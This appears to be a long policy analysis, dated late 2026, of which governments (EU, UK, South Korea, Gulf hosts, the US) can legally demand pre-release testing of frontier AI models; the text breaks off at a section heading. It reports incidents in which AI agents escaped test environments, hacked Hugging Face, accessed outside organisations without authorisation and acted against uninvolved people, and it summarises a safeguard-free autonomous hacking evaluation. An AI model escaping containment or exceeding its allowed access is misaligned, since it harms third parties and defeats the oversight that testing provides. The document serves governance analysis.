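In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission had already sent a first round of information requests to providers around the world about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In October it emerged that the AI Office had also written to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient.

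By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same people said the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

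The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a provider's duties under the Act run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Several parts of the Act support this. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be before training ends. The preamble calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". On this reading, an escape during a test could show that the company had failed to assess its risks properly. The Commission seems to have applied the same reading to an earlier case, since Soares reports that it considers OpenAI to have broken the Act by not reporting an escape in May.

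Other lawyers read the Act as product law, and parts of its text clearly support them. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, points out that the Act is based on concepts such as placing on the market, which are poorly suited to a model that has never been for sale.

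The Commission's guidelines do not settle how a provider's duties apply while a model is being developed. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines tie those duties to the model's first availability on the Union market. The Commission had said it would clarify how they apply during development, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the final text. The guidelines do trace a model's lifecycle back to its large pre-training run, which helps the Commission argue that the duties apply then. But the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice can reject it.

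Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the exception fits poorly when an agent accidentally escapes a test and hacks a real company. In the Act, that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, in which a developer collects data on how a system performs at its intended task.

The two readings conflict less than they appear to. A company that wants to sell a model in Europe must have evaluated it by the time of release, so the AI Office can review how the company handled the risks during development. The exclusion for work before release would also be of little help to a company testing a model already on the EU market, or a new version of one. The Commission's position is weakest for a separate model that nobody in Europe can use yet, because there the exclusion's plain words seem a better guide than a general reference to the lifecycle.

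It therefore matters which models were involved and whether they were available in the EU. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined in September to say which versions were available there. At the same press briefing, its spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that such measures would do much to prevent new incidents, because a provider can shut down one model and continue with another. He told Soares that regulators could examine whether companies keep their promises under the code of practice, and could consider limiting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

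Neither reading depends on where the model was trained. Under the narrower reading, though, a developer could train a model in Abu Dhabi, use it internally, release it in the United States and bring it to Europe six months later. The AI Office would have no clear right to test it until the European launch.

### Trained in Europe, sold elsewhere

Under the market rule, a model trained in the EU can fall outside the AI Act's duties for models. Suppose an American company trains a frontier model in a data centre near Paris, copies the weights to Virginia and sells the model only in the United States and Asia. The duties would not apply, because the company never placed the model on the EU market. The AI Office could not demand the test results or access to the model, even while the weights were in France.

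As the host, the EU would have ample authority under international law, but it has not used that authority in the AI Act. Other European laws, such as data protection law, would still apply to the work in France but do not provide for dangerous-capability evaluations.

The company could lose this exemption if it published the weights for anyone to download, because people in the EU could download them too. If it used the model internally in a way that affected the rights of people in Europe, the Commission would probably treat the model as being on the market. If the company's Paris office built the model into a tool for its own staff, the Act's rules on AI systems could apply, because they cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU.

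Few companies would turn down European customers just to avoid these duties. But a lab might train a model in France only for internal research, or sell it elsewhere for a while before launching it in Europe. In either case, the AI Office would have a clearer right to test a model trained in Abu Dhabi and sold in Berlin than the one trained in France.

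## What can the UK institute and its counterparts do without legal powers?

No British law entitles the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to see a model before its release. It has still tested many of the most capable American models early because their developers agreed. This voluntary testing probably gave Britain a better early view of frontier models in the first half of 2026 than the AI Act gave the EU, since UK AISI got Anthropic's Mythos 5 before its release and the EU's cybersecurity agency got it three months afterwards. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had tested them.

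### A government tester that is not a regulator

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the institute in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

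The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which makes its testers civil servants. That description may be out of date. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, has a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and in September the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, answered press questions about the institute. The Cabinet Office also led a joint press release with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

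UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI. Because it is part of the government, it can also use secret intelligence to design its tests, which a private evaluator usually cannot.

The UK institute has no authority over developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models. Nor does it guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when the institute disagrees with them about a model's safety.

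### What developers have let it test

By 2024 the AI Security Institute had published results for four language models from major companies and carried out several tests before release. In April 2024 it signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart. The two agreed to develop common methods, share information about risks, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. Late in 2024 they went beyond this and jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The memorandum is not a treaty and gives neither government a right to the other country's models.

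The institute kept its access after the change of government in Washington. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that it was among "only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities. That figure comes from the government's own annual report and does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or whether any of them changed a release.

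The most detailed recent example is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute built to measure how well a model can break into computer systems without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through an easier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in.

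OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the models because the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is good evidence of a jump in ability since April, because the older model failed on the same range, but much weaker evidence about what a customer could do to a real company with the public version.

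The example also shows that the institute depends on developers, because it needs their help to test models without safeguards. The comparison so far covers only OpenAI's models, although the institute expects to test other labs' models. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September, but the Zero Energy results came out about three months later. If the testers had thought the model too dangerous to release, they could have told OpenAI and British ministers, but neither they nor the ministers could have ordered a delay.

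In July 2026, models under evaluation at the institute took actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. The worst case involved Mythos 5, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). No outsiders were harmed, and the institute published an incident report and has since tightened the isolation and monitoring of its test systems. A developer deciding whether to hand over a model without safeguards would still have reason to ask about the incident.

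### Would Britain make testing compulsory?

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie urged the new prime minister to keep that promise. By early December 2026 the government had not proposed a general testing law, though it had moved towards a narrower power.

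On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly. On her account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. A developer would come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model.

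Smith opposes the amendment and is writing an opinion piece, so she may be reading its words as broadly as they allow. Even on that reading, the power would suit a model already in use better than one that nobody in Britain has yet received, because a developer becomes a critical supplier only when someone relies on its product. The details would also have to wait for secondary legislation and an industry consultation.

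In November the Commons committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British AI policy. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing on 6 December. He argued on the BBC that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to foreign models if it legislated alone (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)).

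Smith's worry has some basis. He cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no testing law for frontier models, so its 7% must have another cause. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a rough indication of how European rules might affect releases, and those rules include data protection and competition law as well as the AI Act. A British testing law might delay a few releases, but these figures are not evidence that it would cut the country off from new models.

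International law would allow Britain to set conditions on models sold there, as the EU does, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The committee is therefore too pessimistic in describing the American and Chinese firms behind most advanced models as outside Britain's jurisdictional reach. Britain's difficulty is weak bargaining power. Its market is much smaller than the EU's, so a developer would lose less by staying away.

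### The dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for a limited group of approved partners. UK AISI did not get to test it first. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, and that similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

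OpenAI was still cooperating at that point. When asked about Mythos 5.1 on 9 September, the Cabinet Office said that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release the week before, and that it continued to work closely with Anthropic (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats the September releases as covered by the request, which would make Opus 5.5 the second Anthropic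 model withheld that month.

A senior American official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies", and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The official's other reason was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model.

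The official's claim of a consistent policy is hard to check. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra and the earlier Mythos models before release, but the claim could still be true if American agencies tested each model first and finished early enough for the institute to run its own tests. Mythos 5.1, however, was released before the institute tested it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the institute early access. The US government and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, measured between the two newspaper reports. Measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the gap for that model was at least 40 days. The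 reversal only removed the American objection, and each company could still decide what to share.

### Should American agencies test first?

The best argument for the United States going first is defensive. If a model is very good at finding weaknesses in software, early access could let American agencies and companies fix their systems before anyone else uses it. Attackers would then have less to exploit, and other countries would benefit too, because much of the software they run is American. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the request came as the White House weighed the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models. Each additional tester also adds a place from which access or findings could leak, and the July incident showed that even a specialist government team can lose control of a test.

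The US government is also the only one that can readily give orders to the American parent company, so it makes some sense for it to be told first if a test finds something alarming.

The argument against making UK AISI wait or excluding it is that attackers can use the same model against a British hospital as easily as an American one. If a company releases a model before UK AISI has tested it, British defenders lose the head start that American defenders got. A second team also catches problems that the first misses, and UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI, so having it test last may make the testing worse overall. Both teams could work at the same time through separate connections to the model, since neither needs the weights. The security case for excluding a close intelligence ally is also weaker when private American companies already have the model.

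A short American head start is defensible if companies then delay release until the allies have tested the model. The autumn request, as officials described it, did not ask companies to wait. British officials could therefore learn about an American model after its first American customers do, which is not necessary for the security of American systems.

The request had no known legal force. Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and the June export order was no longer in effect. But Commerce had kept the option of restoring that order, so Anthropic had good reason to treat a White House request as close to a command. UK AISI therefore depended on the consent of both the developer and the developer's home government. Its 2024 memorandum with the American institute covered shared methods and information about risks, but did not promise access to American companies' models.

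The official's stated reason was that the companies were American, which would still be true if Anthropic had trained Mythos 5.1 in Abu Dhabi. If a French company trained a model in Texas, the US government would need other grounds to object, and it might find them.

### Institutes in five other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India each have one. None of these five can compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and by the end of 2025 none had published a test of an American frontier model that was still unreleased.

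| Country | Power to compel | Record of testing before release | Reach over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | None for the institute; the government can investigate harms and give guidance, without fines | Mainly guides to evaluation and red teaming | By agreement, including one with Anthropic in 2025 |
| South Korea | None for the institute; the science ministry can demand documents and order corrections | Developers assess their own largest models | Covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users |
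| Singapore | None | Mainly joint tests of released models | By agreement |
| Canada | None; a proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 | Mainly research | By agreement |
| India | None | Mainly research projects at universities | By agreement |

The institutes also differ in how they are organised. Japan put its institute inside a government-backed information technology agency, and Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and it shares the acronym CAISI with the US body. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of research institutions. A university centre may be good at developing tests, but it is poorly placed to receive state secrets or to press a foreign company for access to an unreleased model.

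South Korea has gone furthest in law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. As in California, the computing threshold applies wherever the model is trained.

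A foreign AI company with no address or office in South Korea must also appoint a local representative if it meets any of three thresholds: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea over three months. The representative submits the safety reports and responds to the ministry. This gives officials a local contact, as the EU's AI Act does.

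Appointing a representative does not bring the model into the country, though. The Act relies on the developer's own assessment and does not give South Korea's institute a right to test the model before release. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative or obey a corrective order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would hardly matter to a frontier developer. The developer would care more about its reputation and about an order to suspend a service, which the ministry can issue if it finds a violation.

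### What the network of institutes can share

An international network of AI safety institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

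The network mostly works on testing methods. If the Japanese and British institutes get different scores from the same model, they need to know whether the model behaves differently in Japanese or they ran the test differently. Shared software helps, and several institutes use Inspect, the free testing framework UK AISI wrote. Britain also planned to publish its best practice on evaluations at the institutes' meeting in July 2026, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

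Members ran three joint exercises in the first year:

- In November 2024, British, American and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented facts and ability in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the scores.
- In early 2025, members tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Korean, Farsi and Swahili. The safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English.
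- In mid-2025, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

These exercises used models that were already available, so no developer had to trust ten governments with an unreleased one. They were good practice for the testers but did not give any member early warning of a new model.

No network rule requires a member to share its results on an unreleased model with other members. A developer usually gives access on condition that the tester keeps its findings confidential, so sharing depends on the terms of each agreement. When the American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, it announced that it would give the companies feedback in close collaboration with the British institute. Such an arrangement lets two institutes compare findings but does not entitle the Canadian or Japanese institute to see them.

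British law may further limit which countries Britain can share information with. The government's plans for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would restrict international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Telecompaper. That would exclude Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, which are all members of the network. The limit would apply to information that Britain collects under the bill, so the institute could presumably still share the results of voluntary tests if the developer agreed.

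These institutes can test any model whose weights are public without anyone's permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute shut out by every American developer could still measure roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier. Those results would help it prepare its country's defences against widely available models, but would come too late to influence the release of a new closed model.

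## What can the country that hosts the data centre demand?

A host state can learn a lot about a training run from within its own territory, including how many chips are running, who rents them and for how long. Finding out whether the model is dangerous is much harder, because the developer may test a copy in another country and never store the results at the site. Public accounts of the Gulf deals mention no right for the host or the United States to test a model.

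### The host's means

What a host may order depends on its own laws and on any promises it made to attract the developer. Most governments will have some version of the following:

| Means | Facts about computing use | Facts about the weights | Evaluation results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and operating licences | Size of the site, its power supply, perhaps its intended use | How the operator plans to protect them | Only if the licence makes the developer report them |
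| Orders to disclose data | Customers, chips rented, dates | Records of storage and transfers, perhaps encrypted copies | Only if a company in the country holds them |
| Security inspections | Number and type of chips installed | Where copies are and who can reach them | Usually nothing |
| Ownership stakes | Board papers on customers and revenue | Usually nothing | Perhaps a summary, if the stake is in the developer itself |
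| Contract terms | Whatever the parties agree | Rules on custody and deletion | Whatever the parties agree, including early access |
| Control of the power supply | How much electricity the site uses, and when | Nothing | Nothing directly |

Electricity use can suggest whether a data centre is training a model and how much computation it could have done. Training tends to keep a cluster busy day and night for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls over the day. A steady 100 megawatts could run about 70,000 Nvidia H100 chips, allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its cooling and other equipment. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, together they could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, twice the threshold in California's law. The electricity meter would not show whether the chips had trained one large model or ten smaller ones.

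A licence is the host country's most promising way to get evaluation results, because the host can ask for them before it approves the project. A planning authority would normally ask about power, water and noise, but a government could also require the developer to hand over a summary of its tests before each model release. The developer can still take the project elsewhere before the site is built. Once the chips are running, the host has more leverage, but new conditions may break its earlier promises. It could threaten to cut the power, for example, but doing so would also stop the work it wanted to attract.

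### Computing records, weights and test results

Proposals for regulating AI usually treat information about computing separately from information about safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, proposes that governments require notice of frontier training runs and reports on large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. Under a separate duty, AI companies would share the results of safety tests. This matters to the host country because the cloud operator on its territory can supply the computing records but probably has no test results.

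If a host had the weights in usable form, it could run its own tests and could also remove the safeguards by further training. But having the machines is not enough, because a developer can encrypt its saved checkpoints and keep the keys in its own country. The chips have to process unencrypted data during training, though some newer ones can shield their memory from the operator's staff. If officials cut the power before entering the building, the weights in the chips' memory would be lost and only the encrypted files would remain. The host would learn more by secretly tapping a running system than by raiding the building, but the developer and its home government would regard the tapping as espionage.

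Evaluation results may never be in the host country. OpenAI could copy a checkpoint from Abu Dhabi to California, then test it and write the report there. Even if it ran the tests on the chips in Abu Dhabi, it could send the logs straight to California. An order to the cloud operator would then produce nothing, and an order to OpenAI's local subsidiary would work only if the subsidiary had the report or could get it.

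### What is public about the Gulf deals

G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus and will operate it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's May 2025 announcement. The announcement reserves the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. It also commits the U.S. and UAE governments to work together on "know-your-customer" checks, which establish who is renting the chips.

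Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon afterwards, cites reports that the UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia AI chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres on the campus. The Saudi deal covered about one gigawatt of computing capacity, starting with an order for 18,000 chips. The analysis also lists terms the governments had not disclosed, including how much say the United States would have over the chips' use, what security information it would receive, who could use the data centres remotely, and the penalties for violations.

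The UAE government is so closely connected to the operator, G42, that it hardly needs a formal order to find out who is renting the chips. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. G42 also controls Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. In 2021 G42 owned 60% of Khazna and the state-owned telecommunications company e& owned the other 40%, though the shares may have changed since.

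Sheikh Tahnoun also heads the investor MGX, one of the first four equity funders of OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States. MGX's stake could give it some information about the project's finances and construction plans. It would not automatically entitle MGX to see OpenAI's safety tests, because owning part of Stargate does not make MGX a shareholder in OpenAI.

The Saudi government could get Humain's records in a similar way, because its sovereign wealth fund backs the company. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the export of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42 and Humain. According to Just Security, the approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and covered enough chips to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. Washington could have learned a good deal about the sites from that reporting, but it would still have needed to evaluate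 the models separately, since the reports cover where chips are and who uses them.

The United States eased its export rules for the UAE in July 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* announced that the UAE would join the group of countries those rules treat most favourably, which makes the UAE government and approved companies eligible to receive controlled items without individual licences. The Emirati subsidiaries of American AI companies can also apply for approval, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

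The US export rule for the UAE sets up company-by-company approval for advanced chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) adds that the rule widens the exceptions to licensing but does not abolish it. Just Security's claim that the rule gives the UAE and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology therefore overstates what the rule itself does. But an approved company may no longer need a licence for each shipment, so Washington would have to attach any testing condition to the approval.

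Sources also disagree about what the UAE promised in return. According to Morgan Lewis, the Commerce Department cited Emirati commitments to protect sensitive American technology. Just Security found no sign of new security commitments and says the conditions on earlier shipments no longer apply to companies such as G42. It also mentions a reported promise that G42 will become an American company owned mostly by American investors. That would give the United States a stronger claim to the operator's records, but the buildings would still be under Emirati law.

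Neither the Commerce announcement nor Just Security's two analyses mention a right for any of the governments to test models or see evaluation results. This is only weak evidence that no such right exists, because the governments have not published many of the terms. The published terms mostly concern who gets the chips and how to keep the chips and their computing power away from China.

### Data embassies

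A host can also promise in advance not to use some of its powers, as it does when it agrees to host a "data embassy", a data centre that operates under another country's law. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

Saudi Arabia proposed a much broader version in April 2025, in a draft Global AI Hub Law. The draft would let foreign states and companies host data in the kingdom under foreign law. Despite its name, it would not regulate AI models. A hub could be a whole data centre or a physically separate part of one (Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025)). The draft has three types of hub. One is a "private hub", which a foreign government (the "guest country") would operate alone (DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025)).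 A private hub would not suit a company like OpenAI unless the US government ran the site on its behalf. But the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the draft also aims to attract private companies, so one of the other types might fit better.

Suppose an American lab trained a model in a Saudi hub under American law. If Saudi officials ordered the operator to hand over the weights or a test report stored there, the operator could reply that American law governed the data and that the request had to go through the United States. Saudi Arabia would have given up its simplest legal route to the model. Officials might still learn how much electricity the hub used, since the local power company's records would not be hosted data. Whether Saudi inspectors could enter would depend on the final law and the agreement with the guest country.

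In international law, an ordinary embassy remains on the host's territory, but the host's officials may not enter without permission. Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* can therefore mislead when it says that data embassies, like traditional ones, would count as part of the foreign country's territory. A data embassy needs the host to promise similar protection, and the host can end the arrangement. Under the Saudi draft, a guest country would then have 120 days to retrieve its data, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM. That is ample time to copy the weights but not to replace a large cluster of chips, so the host would keep much of its leverage over the developer.

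A data embassy under American law would mainly exclude the host country's authorities. It would not lead to a government test, since American law does not require one.

Saudi Arabia had not enacted the draft when CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* described it. Commentators also suggested data embassies for the American deals in the Gulf in 2025, but Just Security could not tell whether US officials had adopted the idea or whether local partners would accept it.

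### When the United States was the host

The United States hosts more AI computing than any other country, and it came close to requiring reports on foreign labs' training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing power. If a foreign customer used their chips to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, they would have had to tell the department. The text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), asked for the following:

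- the customer's name, address, ultimate owners, means of payment and contact details, along with the internet addresses used to manage the account
- the estimated number of operations in the training run, and its expected start and end dates
- training practices, including the type of chip
- policies for protecting the model weights, and any serious security breaches involving weights or source code in the past four years

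The cloud company would have had 15 days to report, starting from the deal or from when it learned or had reason to believe that the deal was covered. If a French lab had booked a large cluster in Virginia for the summer, Commerce could have known about the training run before it began. A deal could also have become covered later, if changes during training gave the company reason to think the model would meet the technical conditions. Commerce planned to set those conditions in a separate document, so the proposal did not specify how large a model had to be to meet them.

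The list did not include evaluation results. Commerce could have asked follow-up questions about activities or risks that concerned national security, and the cloud company would have had 15 days to answer, but it could not have passed on a test report it had never seen. Under the proposal, Commerce would have learned who was training a model and on what scale, but only the foreign developer could have told it what the model could do.

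The rule would also have reached some sites abroad. It covered the foreign branches of American cloud companies and would have required those companies to collect the same reports from foreign resellers of their services. It excluded their foreign subsidiaries unless they were resellers. A French lab's training run in Bahrain might therefore have been reportable if Amazon operated there through a branch, but not if Amazon operated through a separate local company that did not resell its parent's services. The proposal was thus based partly on where the data centre was and partly on the nationality of the cloud company.

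Companies objected in 2021, when the US Commerce Department was considering only identity checks and restrictions on suspicious foreign users. Some warned that malicious users would know how to evade the checks, and others that foreign customers would switch to foreign cloud companies. Any host country that demands more than its rivals risks losing customers this way, though in 2024 few other places could host the largest training runs.

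Commerce never finalised the rule. The requirement to report training runs was based on President Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that work on proposed rules under the order stopped when it was revoked. The identity checks were based mainly on an order from January 2021, so Commerce could return to them without a new order. The policy database AGORA still lists the whole rule as proposed.

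Congress may give the Commerce Department another way to ask for test results. Export rules do not generally cover the remote use of chips, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains, so a foreign lab can usually rent them in the United States without an export licence. The Remote Access Security Act, which was still waiting for a Senate vote in late July 2026, would let Commerce require one. The Senate's version mentions training models that can help with weapons of mass destruction or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). To apply that wording, officials would need some evidence of what a model could do or was likely to be able to do. They could ask for test results in a licence application, although the bill does not require them to.

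### Will hosts ask for test results?

No published account of the Gulf deals reports a host demanding evaluation results for a foreign lab's model. A host could have asked in private, especially where the same people lead the government and the operator. But no large American training run is known to have taken place in the Gulf, so there may have been little to ask about.

The case for expecting such demands rests on a forecast. A host that asks for little in 2026 could ask for more in 2028, because a developer depends more on a site as it installs more chips there. Just Security suggested in 2025 that if AI became important enough, the Gulf states might decide they needed more control and even try to seize the chips, and asking for a test report would be much milder than that. Gulf leaders also take AI seriously. A foreign official told CSIS that Sheikh Tahnoun expects AI to be able to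 do any human job in the near future, which would give him good reason to want to know what a model trained in his country can do.

The forecast may be wrong. Gulf governments are competing for American labs, and a reputation for demanding confidential reports would not help them. The United States could withdraw the UAE's favourable export status. A host may care more about using the model than reading its test results, and could bargain for early access as a customer. A quiet request for a summary seems more likely than a law that lets the host run its own tests.

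If a host does ask, it can cite the risks it bears. Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline in July, more than four months after the first Iranian attacks. But test results would do little to reduce the risk of missile attacks, because Iran has reason to attack an American data centre whether or not the model inside is good at hacking.

Other risks do depend on the model. Thieves are more likely to target a very capable model, so the people guarding it need to know roughly how dangerous a theft would be. A model that escapes its developer's control could reach local networks first. The host also faces political risk. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with non-oil trade of $82 billion in 2023 by the UAE's estimate, and Beijing might object if a model trained in Abu Dhabi helped the United States carry out cyberattacks on China.

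The same ties to China make the American government reluctant to share full evaluation reports, which can describe unpatched weaknesses in software, ways around a model's safeguards and the limits of the tests themselves. American officials would worry about this information reaching Beijing and about what the UAE might do with it. CSIS cites reports that the Emirati government and the company DarkMatter spied on journalists and activists for years, and that G42 absorbed much of DarkMatter after a scandal in 2019. G42 says it has cut its ties with Chinese technology companies, and Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had watched G42 remove Huawei equipment. But Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese investments went to another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees.

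The security of the buildings is also a concern. CSIS researchers toured a G42 data centre in late 2024, and representatives of G42 and Microsoft told them its controls matched normal American commercial standards. The researchers found nothing to contradict this, but one tour is a limited check. They also doubted that commercial security in either the UAE or the United States would be enough to protect against foreign governments as models improve.

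On balance, the host has a good claim to a warning but a weak claim to the full report. It should know if a model on its territory is dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and it should hear quickly if the model is stolen or escapes. It does not need working attack methods for either purpose. But a host with only a summary has to trust the developer and the developer's government, which both have an obvious interest in keeping the site open.

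## What happens when a Chinese lab trains outside China?

Large Chinese companies already train models abroad, though no leading American lab is known to have done so with a flagship model. The Chinese companies do this to use Nvidia chips that US export rules keep out of China. The US government can cut off much of that computing power, and the Chinese government can delay a public launch in China. But no government involved has a clear right to test these models for dangerous capabilities before release, and American testers have had to wait until Chinese developers made their models available.

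### Who trains where

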